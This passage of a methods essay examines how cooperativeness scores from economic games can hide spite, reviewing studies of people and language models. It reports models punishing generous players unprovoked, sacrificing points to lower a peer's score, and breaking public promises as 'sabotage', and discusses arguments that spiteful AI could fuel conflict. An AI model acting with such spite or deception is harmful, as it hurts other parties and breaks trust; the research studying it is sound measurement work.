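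*GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests language models in risky strategic situations, applies similar rules to players instead of behaviours. It reports how often the models' joint choices maximise the worse-off player's payoff, and how often they maximise Nash social welfare, the product of the players' payoffs. Taking the minimum across players directly protects the victim of a spiteful act, but taking it across behaviours doesn't, as R's last place shows.

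### Generous when ahead, hostile when behind

Cancelling can also happen inside a single preference. Suppose an agent's utility is

utility = own payoff + α × other's payoff

where α is +0.4 when the agent has more than the other player and −0.4 when it has less. The average α is zero, the same as for an agent that cares only about its own payoff.

With 10 points against the other's 4, the first agent will pay 1 point to give the other 3, because −1 + 0.4 × 3 = +0.2. With 4 points against 10, it will pay 1 point to destroy 3 of the other's, because −1 + 0.4 × 3 is again +0.2. The selfish agent refuses both. A battery of giving games will usually miss the first agent's spite, because the giver usually starts with more money.

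Economists don't regard this pattern as strange. *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025) uses a model by Charness and Rabin (2002) in which a player values

(1 − ρ) × own payoff + ρ × other's payoff when ahead

(1 − σ) × own payoff + σ × other's payoff when behind

with σ below zero and ρ between 0 and 1. The invented agent has ρ = 0.29 and σ = −0.67, which give the same trade-offs as +0.4 and −0.4. In Fehr and Schmidt's theory (1999), these figures become a guilt of 0.29 and an envy of 0.67, so the agent simply dislikes inequality, and dislikes it more when it is behind.

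The average of ρ and σ is −0.19 rather than zero, although the agent makes the same choices. An average weight on others' payoffs therefore depends on how the researcher writes the formula, while the separate weights describe the same behaviour in either form.

One standard measure does combine everything into a single number. In the social value orientation task, a person makes six choices, each from nine ways of dividing money between themselves and someone else. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) gives the formula:

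angle = arctan((average for other − 50)/(average for self − 50))

A person counts as an individualist if their angle is between −12.04 and 22.45 degrees. The angle is zero if the average amount they give the other person is 50. In principle, that average could come from six choices near 50 or from a mix of generous and hostile choices.

Averaging over agents can hide differences in the same way. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) estimated how much weight each player in a two-person decision task put on the partner's payoff. The average was 0.34 for people and 0.21 for a Llama model playing various personas. When a risk-seeking persona played with a neutral one, the average was 0.00, but the standard deviation was 0.33. Unless that spread is mostly estimation error, the group included both generous and spiteful players rather than uniformly selfish ones.

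### People who give and destroy

Most people in Zizzo and Oswald's experiment paid to burn others' money, but a researcher can't tell from a group's burning rate whether the burners were otherwise generous. To find out, the researcher has to observe the same people both when they can help others and when they can harm them.

Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, came close to this. They had 73 people choose repeatedly between two divisions of money, with each payoff drawn at random from 1 to 5. Some choices let people give up money to help the other player, and others let them give it up to hurt that player. The researchers then estimated each person's envy and guilt, and how much they valued their own payoff and the other player's.

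The average weight on the other person's payoff was 0.05, compared with 0.68 on people's own, which makes the group look nearly selfish. Yet a third of participants put a negative weight on the other person's payoff, which Stanley and colleagues describe as sadistic or spiteful.

That figure probably overstates how common spite is. Many people's weights were close to zero, so estimation error alone will have made some negative. The players also met repeatedly, which gave them reasons to retaliate or to build goodwill. And a slightly negative weight indicates a much weaker motive than a desire to do serious harm. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* describes a general, unconditional preference for doing others great harm as rare in humans. This fits the results of Staněk and colleagues, whose student participants hardly ever burned money unconditionally.

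Altruism and envy correlated at 0.46, which is the most relevant result for a composite score. People who put more weight on the other player's payoff also tended to mind more when they were behind. If this is right, generosity and a willingness to harm richer players go together to some extent.

But the estimation method could have produced the correlation. When a person is behind, the weight on the other's payoff is roughly altruism minus envy. Overestimating both by the same amount barely changes the predicted choices, so errors in the two estimates will tend to be correlated. The average person also doesn't resemble the invented agent. Guilt averaged 0.26 and envy only 0.02, so people were on average fairly generous when ahead and nearly indifferent to the other's payoff when behind.

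### Whether punishment counts as cooperation

Studies with people found that punishment mostly doesn't belong to the same factor as giving, but they don't settle whether punishment should raise or lower a cooperativeness score. The choice matters a great deal for language models. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested eight models with 100 trials per game. The games included a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, and two in which a model could pay to punish someone who had failed to cooperate with it or with a third player.

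Here are the average rates for six of the models, with two scores that weight cooperation and punishment equally (ranks in brackets):

| Model | Cooperates, % | Punishes, % | Score if punishing is cooperative | Score if punishing is uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 98 | 100 | 99 (1) | 49 (2) |
| GPT-4o | 95.5 | 55.5 | 76 (2) | 70 (1) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13 | 92.5 | 53 (3) | 10 (5) |
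| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 89.5 | 45 (4) | 5 (6) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2.5 | 77.5 | 40 (5) | 13 (4) |
| OpenAI o1 | 18 | 31.5 | 25 (6) | 43 (3) |

OpenAI's o1 ranks last under one orientation and third under the other. As with the reversed safety benchmarks, the data don't determine which orientation is right.

Li and Shirado count punishment as a contribution to the group, because the punisher pays to uphold a norm that benefits everyone. That seems right for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which almost always cooperated. It is harder to accept for DeepSeek-R1, which never cooperated in either game but punished other defectors most of the time. DeepSeek-V3 punished often too, but it also gave away 49 per cent of its money in the dictator game. None of this punishment is spite, because the targets had all behaved uncooperatively.

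Punishment can also fail to help the group. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) uses human experiments for comparison, and in these, allowing punishment raised final contributions to a public good from about 3 to 15 tokens out of 20. However, *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) notes that people in sixteen participant pools often punished those who had contributed, and that if punished players can strike back, cooperators become less willing to punish and cooperation breaks down.

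The Cooperative AI Foundation lists punitiveness as a tendency that can promote cooperation or conflict, depending on the context. In *Measurement Research Agenda*, Taylor reserves the word for disproportionately large punishments and says researchers must distinguish punitiveness from norm enforcement and deterrence. Researchers can't make this distinction from a total count of punishments. They have to record whom the agent punished, how severely, and whether the punishment could change anyone's later behaviour.

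### Unprovoked harm by language models

Teo's experiment does record whom the models punished. Six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model, played a ten-round public goods game in groups of four. After each round, a player could pay 1 token to remove 3 from another, anonymously. The last column shows how much more punishment a player received for each extra token contributed:

| Model size (parameters) | Final contribution, out of 20 | Extra punishment per token contributed |
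|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 billion | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 billion | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 billion | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 billion | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 billion | 7.5 | −0.25 |

The three model sizes that contributed most also directed their punishment at generous players. The 32-billion-parameter model contributed least but tended to punish those who gave little. A score based only on contributions would rank it last and would not show that the other three punished generous players.

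This looks like generosity alongside spite. Retaliation doesn't explain it, since punishment received in one round hardly correlated with punishment dealt in the next. In the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models, the pattern was even stronger in the first round, before anyone had been punished.

This result may only reflect poor understanding, however. The prompt lists each player's contribution, and the model must decide how many punishment points to give each player, so a small model might simply give larger numbers to players with larger contributions. The result is also unstable. In the first round the 7-billion-parameter model punished low contributors instead, and the pattern changed with the wording of the instructions. Teo presents the result as a secondary observation that needs replication.

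In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) offered eight models a choice between divisions of points. In one set, a model could take 5 points while a peer got 7, or take 4 while the peer got 2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet consistently chose the second option, explaining that both models would gain. Compared with the first option, though, it got 1 point less and the peer got 5 less. Llama 4 Maverick went further in another set, choosing options that imposed heavy losses on the peer and also reduced its own points.

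These choices show that the models would give up points for a relative advantage, which isn't necessarily spite. The prompt described a 100-point evaluation and included whether the model was ahead or behind, so lowering the peer's score could look like part of winning. The "self-first" measure is also scored backwards. It equals zero when a model takes as many points as it can and rises as it takes fewer, so a high value indicates sacrifice, although Ramamoorthy and colleagues interpret it as self-interest.

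More recent models sometimes harm both themselves and others. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) had models announce a move publicly before choosing one, and it counts a broken promise as sabotage if breaking it lowers both the model's own payoff and the group's welfare. In groups of five, the average sabotage rate across six games ranged from 3 per cent for GPT-5 to 14 per cent for DeepSeek-v3.2, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 13 per cent. Nearly all the cases came from two of the games, and no model committed sabotage in the diner's dilemma or the public goods game. A general wish to harm others should appear in more of the games, so miscalculation is at least as plausible an explanation.

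Agent P pays to make an innocent partner lose in one round and to make a partner gain in another, with no contest to win. None of these experiments gave a language model that choice. There is therefore very little evidence that strong generosity and strong spite occur together in one agent. The evidence in people is one correlation that the estimation method may have inflated, and the evidence in language models is one unstable pattern in small models. Agent P is an illustration of what a score could miss rather than a pattern researchers have commonly found.

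### Why spite is a separate risk

Even if such agents are rare, missing one could have serious consequences. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with extreme suffering, defines spite as an intrinsic motivation, at least under some conditions, to frustrate others' preferences. This definition is broader than the one used for agent P because it covers vengefulness as well as unprovoked harm. It excludes punishment that an agent uses only as a means to something else, such as deterrence.

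The main concern is conflict between powerful AI systems. Suppose two agents dispute 10 points. They can settle for 5 each, or fight, which destroys 4 points and leaves the winner with 6. An agent with a 60 per cent chance of winning expects 3.6 points from a fight, and its opponent expects 2.4. A selfish agent therefore settles. If the agent instead values each of its opponent's points at −0.6, settling is worth 5 − 3 = 2 and fighting is worth 3.6 − 1.44 = 2.16, so it fights. Generosity towards other agents would not change this decision.

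A spiteful system could also create suffering as an end in itself, whereas a selfish system would create suffering only if it gained something. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that agents tend to protect their own preferences, so a spiteful preference may persist. For the same reason, preventing spite during training could reduce harm even if developers fail to give the system the intended goals.

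Spite might arise if developers select agents for outscoring each other, since lowering a rival's score then works as well as raising one's own. Agents might also learn it by imitating vengeful people, or because it makes others afraid to provoke them. The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes remedies that include rewarding absolute rather than relative performance. One objection is that others may offer worse deals to a less spiteful AI. The Center expects this effect to be small, but it isn't confident that its remedies would work on a system whose other goals have gone wrong.

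It is not known whether spite is a single trait, and finding out requires an intervention, not just correlations. Taylor describes a project that trains a model to behave spitefully in simple scenarios based on the prisoner's dilemma, then tests whether it also does so elsewhere. If the behaviour carries over widely, a few burning games could give useful warning of spite in other situations. If it doesn't, each important situation needs its own test in the battery.

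### Two scores, a threshold or a full profile

The simplest remedy is to report generosity and harm separately. P then appears as 90 and 80, Q as 55 and 45, and R as 10 and 0. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) does something similar by counting each model's transgressions and cooperative transfers in a simulated struggle to survive. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 24.7 transgressions and 0.4 transfers per run, while Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B had neither. In a combined score, the second model's inactivity could easily count as a lack of cooperation. But two scores don't produce a ranking, and each is still an average. The agent that burns only when behind would have a moderate harm score, which wouldn't show when it is dangerous.

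A threshold does allow a ranking. The researcher excludes every agent that burns more than a set percentage of the time and ranks the rest by generosity. With a limit of 50 per cent, Q ranks first, R ranks second, and P is excluded. With a limit of 10 per cent, only R remains. This method suits deciding which agents to deploy, because generosity cannot make up for burning above the limit.

The researcher has to justify the limit and needs a lot of data to enforce it. Suppose the limit is 10 per cent and the researcher runs 20 burning rounds. An agent whose true rate is 8 per cent will exceed the limit by chance 21 per cent of the time, and an agent whose true rate is 15 per cent will pass 40 per cent of the time.

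A full profile reports behaviour in each situation, such as when the agent is ahead or behind, and when the other player has cooperated, defected or done nothing. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this approach to a model's preferences, estimating altruism and inequality weights together from choices made when the model is ahead and when it is behind. It also estimates how error-prone the choices are, which matters because an agent that burns by mistake in a burning game looks spiteful.

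Stanley and colleagues' results suggest that the extra detail is worthwhile. A formula with one weight for each player's payoff achieved 38 per cent of the possible improvement over chance in explaining people's choices, compared with 95 per cent for their seven-parameter formula. Part of that gain comes from letting the effect of money be non-linear, so the gain doesn't show how much it helps to distinguish between being ahead and being behind. Their version of Charness and Rabin's model, which does make that distinction, also reached only 38 per cent, but it didn't allow negative weights.

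A profile covering six situations, each with 50 chances to give and 50 to burn, takes 600 rounds per agent, which is too many for most human participants but manageable for a language model. Even then, a rate near 50 per cent would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

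## Whether the score predicts behaviour outside the games

A cooperativeness score is of little use for choosing an agent unless behaviour in the games carries over to other situations. Comparing the score with outcomes outside the battery also tests both the reflective and the formative reading of it.

If one trait drives choices in all the games and also affects an outcome such as donating to charity, each game should correlate with donations only because it reflects that trait. A game that loads twice as strongly on the trait should correlate twice as strongly with donations, and the average of the games should predict donations better than any single game. For example, if the trait correlates at 0.30 with donations and ten games each load on it at 0.6, each game correlates at 0.18 with donations and their average at 0.28.

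A composite need not predict donations as well as its ten results do when used separately. But if the separate results predict much better, adding them up has lost useful information. Researchers have to make this comparison on new agents, because in the data used for fitting, ten separate coefficients always predict at least as well as one score.

### The proportionality test

With two or more outcomes, researchers can check whether a single score is enough. Franke, Preacher and Rigdon (2008), in *Proportional structural effects of formative indicators*, derive the test from the causal-formative model. A game's effect on outcome j is its own γ multiplied by βⱼ, the latent variable's effect on that outcome, so the ratio of two games' effects is

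γ₁βⱼ / γ₂βⱼ = γ₁ / γ₂

The outcome drops out, so the ratio must be the same for every outcome. The effects can all change sign together if the score raises one outcome and lowers another, but one game's effect can't change sign alone.

Here are two invented versions of a study with two games. The coefficients come from regressing each outcome on both games:

| Outcome | Dictator game | Public goods game | Ratio |
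|---|---|---|---|
| Donations | 0.30 | 0.15 | 2 |
| Effort in a group project, version A | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2 |
| Effort in a group project, version B | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

In version A, a score that counts the dictator game twice predicts both donations and effort as well as the two games do separately. In version B, no single score can do this. If the games are uncorrelated and have equal variances, the score that best predicts donations explains only 42 per cent of the variance in effort that the two games explain together. A plain average reaches 90 per cent for donations and 74 per cent for effort, so a single score can still be a tolerable compromise when it predicts less well than the separate games.

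If a composite carries all the effects, the same ratios must hold with its weights in place of the γs. They must also hold under the reflective model, where the regression coefficients are proportional to λᵢ/Var(εᵢ), the best weights for estimating the trait. Passing the test therefore doesn't show which interpretation of a score is right.

### When passing means little

A model can fit well overall even when one of the causes doesn't follow the ratios the model requires. Franke and colleagues reanalysed survey data on how well companies met their legal, economic and philanthropic responsibilities. They treated the three as causes of "corporate citizenship", which in turn affected customer loyalty, business performance and employee commitment. All three coefficients were significant and the comparative fit index was 0.98. But the effects of economic responsibility didn't follow the required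 ratios, and the model fitted much better when economic responsibility affected the outcomes directly (chi-square fell from 15.62 to 3.36, with two fewer degrees of freedom).

The test is also too easy to pass if the outcomes are nearly the same. In data on 331 films, Franke and colleagues combined the drawing power of the stars, director and producer into "personnel attractiveness". The ratios of the three components' effects held within each of three pairs of outcomes: the numbers of cinema screens in the first and second weeks, two measures of reviews, and short-term and long-term box office. But the outcomes in each pair correlated at 0.83 or more, so almost any predictors would have had proportional effects on them. The weights changed from pair to pair. Star power mattered most for screens and director power for box office, while only director power significantly predicted reviews.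 A model with all eight outcomes, including video and DVD rentals, fitted very badly.

Franke and colleagues also give an example of how outcomes can change a score's meaning. Beer, wine and spirits add up to alcohol intake if the outcome is drunkenness, but to liquid or calorie intake if the outcome is feeling full. A demanding test of a cooperativeness score would therefore use varied outcomes that cooperativeness should affect, such as sharing information with a colleague and keeping a promise to a customer.

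### Games and reputations

McAuliffe and colleagues compared people's play with what their friends and relatives think of them. The 276 participants, mostly students at the University of Miami, made six decisions as dictator, six as trustor and six as trustee. They rated their own altruism, trust and trustworthiness, and 587 people who knew them rated them on the same questionnaires. Fifty-five participants had no ratings from others.

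A one-factor model of the 18 decisions fitted badly (RMSEA 0.163), while a model with a separate factor for each game fitted well (0.034). These three factors correlated at between 0.53 and 0.63. To represent what the games share, McAuliffe and colleagues used an S-1 bifactor model, which has one specific factor fewer than it has games. One game serves as the reference and has no specific factor. They chose the trustee's decision, so for each round of returning money

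x = λη + ε

and for each round of the dictator game

x = λη + κs + ε

where s is a factor that affects only dictator decisions. The trustor's decisions have a specific factor of their own. The general factor η is thus the stable part of how much people return, and the other games load on it to the extent that they go along with returning. The model fits equally well whichever game is the reference, so the data can't justify the choice. McAuliffe and colleagues chose returning because reciprocity, equity and equality all give people a reason to do it.

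The table shows how people's ratings correlated with the general factor and with the trustee's decisions alone. The calculation for the third column of numbers is explained below.

| Rating | Trustee's decisions alone | General factor | General factor, charity removed | General factor, second session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism, self | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Altruism, others | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
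| Trust, self | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Trust, others | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Trustworthiness, self | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Trustworthiness, others | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

In the first session, all the general factor's correlations were significant except the one with self-rated trustworthiness. Single games were much worse predictors. Dictator giving, for example, correlated at only 0.04 with self-rated altruism and 0.03 with altruism as rated by others. McAuliffe and colleagues conclude that the general factor predicts better than any single game.

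That comparison is probably not like for like. The general factor is defined by the trustee's decisions, so it should correlate with the ratings about as strongly as those decisions do. The gap seems to come from the participants' donations to charity at the end of the session. McAuliffe and colleagues estimated the single-game correlations in a model that regressed every game and rating on donations, which would leave only the correlations that donations don't explain. Controlling for donations in the general factor's correlations, with the standard partial correlation formula, brings all six within 0.03 of the figures for the trustee's decisions alone.

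The evidence that one dimension was enough is stronger. When the team also let the specific factors for the dictator and the trustor predict the ratings, the fit hardly improved for altruism, trust or trustworthiness. As far as a sample of this size can show, any information the games gave about a person's reputation was therefore in what the games had in common.

But this result only partly held when 200 of the participants played again at least a week later. The general factor now significantly predicted only other people's ratings of trustworthiness. Adding the specific factors improved the prediction of trustworthiness (p = 0.02), and the dictator-specific factor replaced the general factor as the predictor of other people's ratings (0.32 compared with 0.08). Players' choices were fairly stable, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.71 between sessions, so a stable score does not necessarily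 predict anything else. McAuliffe and colleagues suspect that the first session taught people that generosity in anonymous games does not earn them a reputation. The smaller sample may explain some of the lost correlations, but probably not all.

McAuliffe and colleagues argue that one can expect correlations of at most 0.2 to 0.3 from a broad trait, since each game also reflects narrower traits and error. That is a fair defence of the trait's existence, but it doesn't make the score good at comparing individuals. Assuming normal distributions and a correlation of 0.20, whichever of two people is higher on the general factor also has the higher rating 56 per cent of the time. With a correlation of 0.33, the figure is 61 per cent.

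### Climate beliefs in New Zealand

Claessens, Kelly and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperative phenotype predicts climate change belief and pro-environmental behaviour*, tested outcomes much further from the games. They had 897 New Zealanders from a national survey play a dictator game, a trust game in both roles, a public goods game and a stag hunt, in which a group project pays off only if all four players contribute. They modelled the cooperative phenotype as a latent factor underlying all five decisions. This factor correlated at 0.16 with belief in and concern about climate change, and at 0.10 with answers to a single question about making sacrifices to protect the environment.

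Claessens and colleagues acknowledge that these correlations are small, and both weakened when the team controlled for which political party people supported. Green Party supporters had higher cooperation scores than supporters of the two largest parties. Cooperative people may join greener parties and pick up their beliefs there, or something else about Green voters may explain both. The link with sacrifices also weakened when the team controlled for agreeableness, honesty-humility or narcissism.

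The study gives little reason to prefer a battery of games to a single game. Claessens and colleagues repeated the main analyses with the public goods contribution as the only predictor and got largely the same results. The two outcomes are also poorly suited to estimating a causal-formative variable, which requires that neither outcome influences the other. In the model that fitted slightly better, cooperativeness affected belief and belief affected sacrifices, with almost no direct link between cooperativeness and sacrifices (0.03).

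### Teams of language models writing reports

Affonso argues that an official scheme for certifying AI agents on capability alone would not show whether they cooperate. But he says researchers still need to test whether the dispositions in his 38 games carry over to conversations with real money at stake. Kumar and colleagues have gone further with their six games.

The researchers set up teams of agents, all running on the same model, to analyse a data set and write a scientific report. A data team, a modelling team, an evaluation team and a writing team worked in turn and shared a budget. The data were synthetic, so the researchers knew the right answers. They ran 17,388 simulations in 3,473 combinations of model and conditions. Another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, graded each report for accuracy, quality and completeness.

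They then regressed each grade on all six game results at once, along with the model's size, whether it used extended reasoning, and three capability benchmarks. One of the games is the joint project in which each player should ideally withdraw 6 units, which they call O-Ring. The coefficients show how much a grade, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes when the behaviour rises by one standard deviation and everything else stays the same:

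| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort in the weakest-link (minimum-effort) game | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Withdrawal in O-Ring | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Units taken from the common pool | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| Units taken when players can fine each other | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Contribution in the collective-risk game | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
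| Contribution to one's own group in the public goods game | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

The 95 per cent interval excludes zero for every coefficient except the +0.043 for the common pool and completeness.

Taken at face value, these results fail the proportionality test. The ratio of the weakest-link coefficient to the O-Ring coefficient is −0.83 for accuracy, 0.24 for quality and 0.41 for completeness. The common-pool coefficient is negative for accuracy and strongly positive for quality, while the O-Ring coefficient is negative for all three grades. No single weighting of the six games can therefore suit all three grades.

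The games also don't predict behaviour in the direction that a cooperativeness score would require. Models that took more from the common pool wrote better reports, which Kumar and colleagues suggest may be because greedy models also produce more output at every stage. O-Ring is the only game whose coefficients have the same sign for all three grades, but what that sign means is unclear. Kumar and colleagues describe the better models both as conserving resources and as investing in team production. Only the first description fits the negative coefficients, because players in this game invest by withdrawing units.

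### How much 41 models can show

The evidence is weaker than the 3,473 observations suggest. A model's game results are the same in all its observations, so the regression can estimate the effects of those results only from differences between the 41 models. It uses eleven characteristics of each model (six game results and five controls) to explain those differences.

Two of the eleven are the nearly identical common-pool games with and without fines, and their coefficients for quality are −0.520 and +0.651. Because the signs are opposite, the pair mainly reflects how much more a model takes in one version than in the other. If a model takes one standard deviation more in both, the net effect is only +0.131. If the two results correlate at 0.95, including both makes the standard error of each coefficient about three times as large as it would be if the results were uncorrelated.

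The coefficients also give strange results when combined. If a model is one standard deviation more cooperative than average in four games (more effort, less taken from both pools and more contributed to its group), its predicted accuracy and quality hardly change (+0.012 and −0.019), but its predicted completeness falls by 0.72. The baseline for completeness is 0.43, so the predicted score is below zero, where the scale stops, and the coefficients can't literally describe how cooperative models differ from others.

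The intervals may also be too narrow. The outcome equation that Kumar and colleagues print has no separate intercept for each model, although their regression for play within the games does. Suppose that one model writes unusually good reports for a reason that none of the eleven characteristics captures. Without an intercept of its own, each of its reports counts as fresh evidence about the games. For a predictor that is constant within a model, this understates the standard error by a factor of

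√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of observations per model, here about 85, and ρ is the share of the unexplained variance that lies between models. If ρ is only 0.1, the intervals should be about three times as wide. All three weakest-link coefficients would then be compatible with zero. O-Ring would keep its negative sign for every grade, and the common pool would still change from negative for accuracy to positive for quality. If ρ is 0.3, the common pool's effect on accuracy is uncertain too. The case against a single weighting thus depends heavily on the common-pool coefficients, which the near-duplicate game makes especially hard to estimate.

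Kumar and colleagues' main analysis estimates the models' game dispositions and the effects on reports together, so the reports can influence the estimated dispositions. To check whether this affected the results, they also ran a two-stage version, which estimated the dispositions from the games alone and then used them to predict the grades. Every coefficient kept its sign. The effects of weakest link on completeness and of the pool with fines on accuracy were no longer credible, while the common pool's effect on completeness became credible, at +0.110.

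They conclude that the results are stable, but only the signs of the coefficients stayed the same. For quality, the common-pool coefficient fell from 0.651 to 0.418, and the coefficient for the version with fines shrank by half, from −0.520 to −0.261. The check also doesn't address the missing intercepts, because the second stage uses the same specification.

Grading error is a less likely explanation for the changes of sign. A second judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, agreed well with the first on quality (correlation 0.88) and completeness (0.83) but less well on accuracy (0.59). Random errors in a grade make its coefficients less certain but don't systematically change their ratios. A consistent bias could change the ratios, for instance if the judge gave reports higher quality grades just for being longer.

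Kumar and colleagues also report an analysis that avoids repeated observations by using only one per model. They counted cooperative and self-interested words in the teams' discussions and tested whether models that had played closer to the group's best outcome used these words differently. They found no significant differences after correcting for the number of tests. The small sample limits this result too. With 41 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.31 to be significant, and most of the correlations found in people are weaker.

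### Taking weights from outcomes

Using coefficients like these as the weights of a composite makes sense if the aim is to predict one outcome, such as which models will write complete reports. Kumar and colleagues propose their games as a quick way to screen models before an expensive deployment, and a screening tool only needs to predict well.

However, the resulting score may not measure cooperativeness. If the weights came from the quality grades, taking more from the common pool would get the largest weight, so greedier models would score higher. If the weights came from the accuracy grades, the same behaviour would lower a model's score. Critics of formative measurement warned that a score's meaning could shift in this way, and the shift is harmless only if the researcher names the score after the outcome it predicts.

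Weights fitted to a few dozen models also tend to predict the grades of those models better than the grades of new ones. Even if six numbers per model were pure noise, they would explain 15 per cent of the differences between 41 models on average, and eleven would explain 27 per cent. To find out how well the weights work, a researcher has to fit them on some models and predict the grades of others. Leaving out whole families is safer than leaving out single models, because the 41 models come from only 12 families and much of a model's grade may be predictable from its relatives. The researcher can use the same held-out models to check whether the fitted weights predict better than a plain average, and whether either predicts better than the six results used separately.
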